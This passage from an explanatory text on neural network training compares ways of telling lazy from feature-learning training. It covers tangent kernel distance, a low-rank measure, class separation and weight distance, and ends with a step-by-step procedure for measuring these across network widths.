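| Low-rank measure | running the examples through the network | examines only the last hidden layer |

Computing the kernel takes a lot of memory and computation. For 100 images, 10 outputs and 10 million parameters, the gradients contain 10 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Computing the kernel in blocks or using fewer examples reduces the memory needed, but the work still grows with the size of the network.

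A small kernel distance can also be misleading. In the balanced linear example with $d$ input dimensions, the kernel distance is $1/(d+3)$, so it falls from 0.20 in two dimensions to 0.01 in 100. In both cases, $w$ turns by 90 degrees and the linear solution leaves 40% of the residual, so comparing the network with its linearised model shows that training is not lazy.

Kernels can change for unhelpful reasons too. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, trained a network on MNIST with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate. It learned nothing, and its accuracy stayed at about 10%. Even so, the similarity between the starting and final kernels of its last hidden layer fell from 1.0 to 0.20. (This kernel uses inner products of hidden vectors instead of gradients, which makes it much cheaper.)

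Nam and colleagues propose a low-rank measure that does not refer to the starting point. A network that has learned features strongly tends to use only about as many directions in its last hidden layer as it has outputs. The measure compares the hidden vectors with the outputs. It ranges from 0, when those directions match perfectly, to 1, and higher values indicate lazier training.

They tested it by dividing the targets by a constant, which makes training lazier as the constant grows:

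| Targets divided by | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank measure | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Similarity to the starting kernel | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Test accuracy | 92.7% | 92.4% | 88.3% |

Only the low-rank measure rose steadily with the constant. Similarity to the starting kernel was low in all three networks and did not rank them correctly. But the low-rank measure relies on the assumption that feature learning leads to few directions, and it can't show whether an earlier layer changed.

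Accuracy cannot replace these tests. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label into the first 10 pixels of each MNIST training image and a random label into the same pixels of each test image. A network with all its layers trained learned to rely on these pixels and did badly on the test images. A network with only its last layer trained, which is lazy by construction, did better because it used the whole image.

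Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* for measuring how well the hidden layer separates the classes. They treat the hidden vectors of each class as a cloud of points and calculate the fewest random dimensions needed to separate the clouds with a flat boundary. In two-layer networks, this measure distinguished degrees of feature learning better than relative weight change did.

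They also examined recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, with 300 hidden units. Networks whose starting weight matrices had low rank changed more during training, as earlier work on weight movement had found. The networks that changed more had started with less useful features, but all the networks ended with about the same separation between classes.

### Kernel change in practical networks

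Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs and then more slowly, at a roughly constant rate. The slowdown also occurred with a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate do not explain it.

They then trained the full network up to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linear expansion around the current weights, and continued training the linear version. Linearising after three or four epochs reduced the error to less than about a third of that from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the accuracy of a fully trained network. Much of the useful change in the kernel therefore happens early, but the distance from initialisation weights movement equally whenever it occurs.

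Small learning rates did not make the network lazy. Full training beat linearised training even at a very low rate, if the comparison began in the first few epochs. Chizat and colleagues had also found that convolutional image classifiers performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, so laziness is unlikely to explain their success.

Kunin and colleagues later linked the kernel's early movement to neurons switching on and off rather than to large parameter shifts. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) found that networks with small starting weights developed low-dimensional hidden representations, while lazy networks kept the high-dimensional ones set by initialisation. Only the networks with small starting weights generalised to a region of inputs left out of training. In 2026, Urfin and colleagues also saw the kernel move in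 a diffusion model. None of these results shows how kernel change scales with width in large modern networks.

### Do the features of lazy networks change?

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, by St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, argues that hidden activations do change during training in very wide networks. In its experiments with very wide ReLU networks, the change in each hidden neuron's activation tended to zero as the width grew, but the norm of all the changes together did not. The paper also proves that the activations of the last hidden layer change during training.

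Both results fit the usual scaling. As with the weights, tiny changes in many neurons can add up to a total that does not shrink as the network gets wider. But the hidden vector also gets longer, so if the total change is 1, the relative change falls from about 1% at a width of 10,000 to 0.1% at a width of one million.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as feature learning. Yang and colleagues require a relative change that does not vanish with width, whereas St-Arnaud and colleagues count the total change. Their result shows that the hidden layer of a lazy network can change in at least one norm, but it does not imply that the tangent kernel changes.

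### A procedure for using distance

These steps avoid most of the problems above:

1. **Fix the parameterisation and the stopping rule.** Stop every network at the same training loss, and record the distance at several earlier losses too. This shows whether the weights move away and return, and whether the features change late.
2. **Vary the width over at least four doublings, with several random starts at each width.** From 256 to 4,096 units, a quantity that scales as $1/\sqrt m$ falls by a factor of 4 and one that scales as $1/m$ by a factor of 16. Over a single doubling, the factors are only 1.4 and 2, and random variation can hide the difference.
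3. **Report each layer's distance, starting norm and relative distance.** Include the spectral norm for matrices between hidden layers, and state the optimiser and how much of the starting weights survives weight decay. Also give the distance of the whole network, since the relative distance of one layer can be identical in lazy and rich networks.
4. **Measure the kernel on the same examples at every width.** Report both the kernel distance and the change in the kernel's norm, because the kernel distance ignores a change in overall scale. At the smaller widths, train the linearised network as well.
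5. **Compare the trends.** If the kernel change falls towards zero with width and the linearised network makes increasingly similar predictions, training is approaching the lazy regime. If the distance shrinks but the kernel change does not, the network is still learning features. If the weights move far and the kernel stays fixed, check whether most of the movement is in the output layer.
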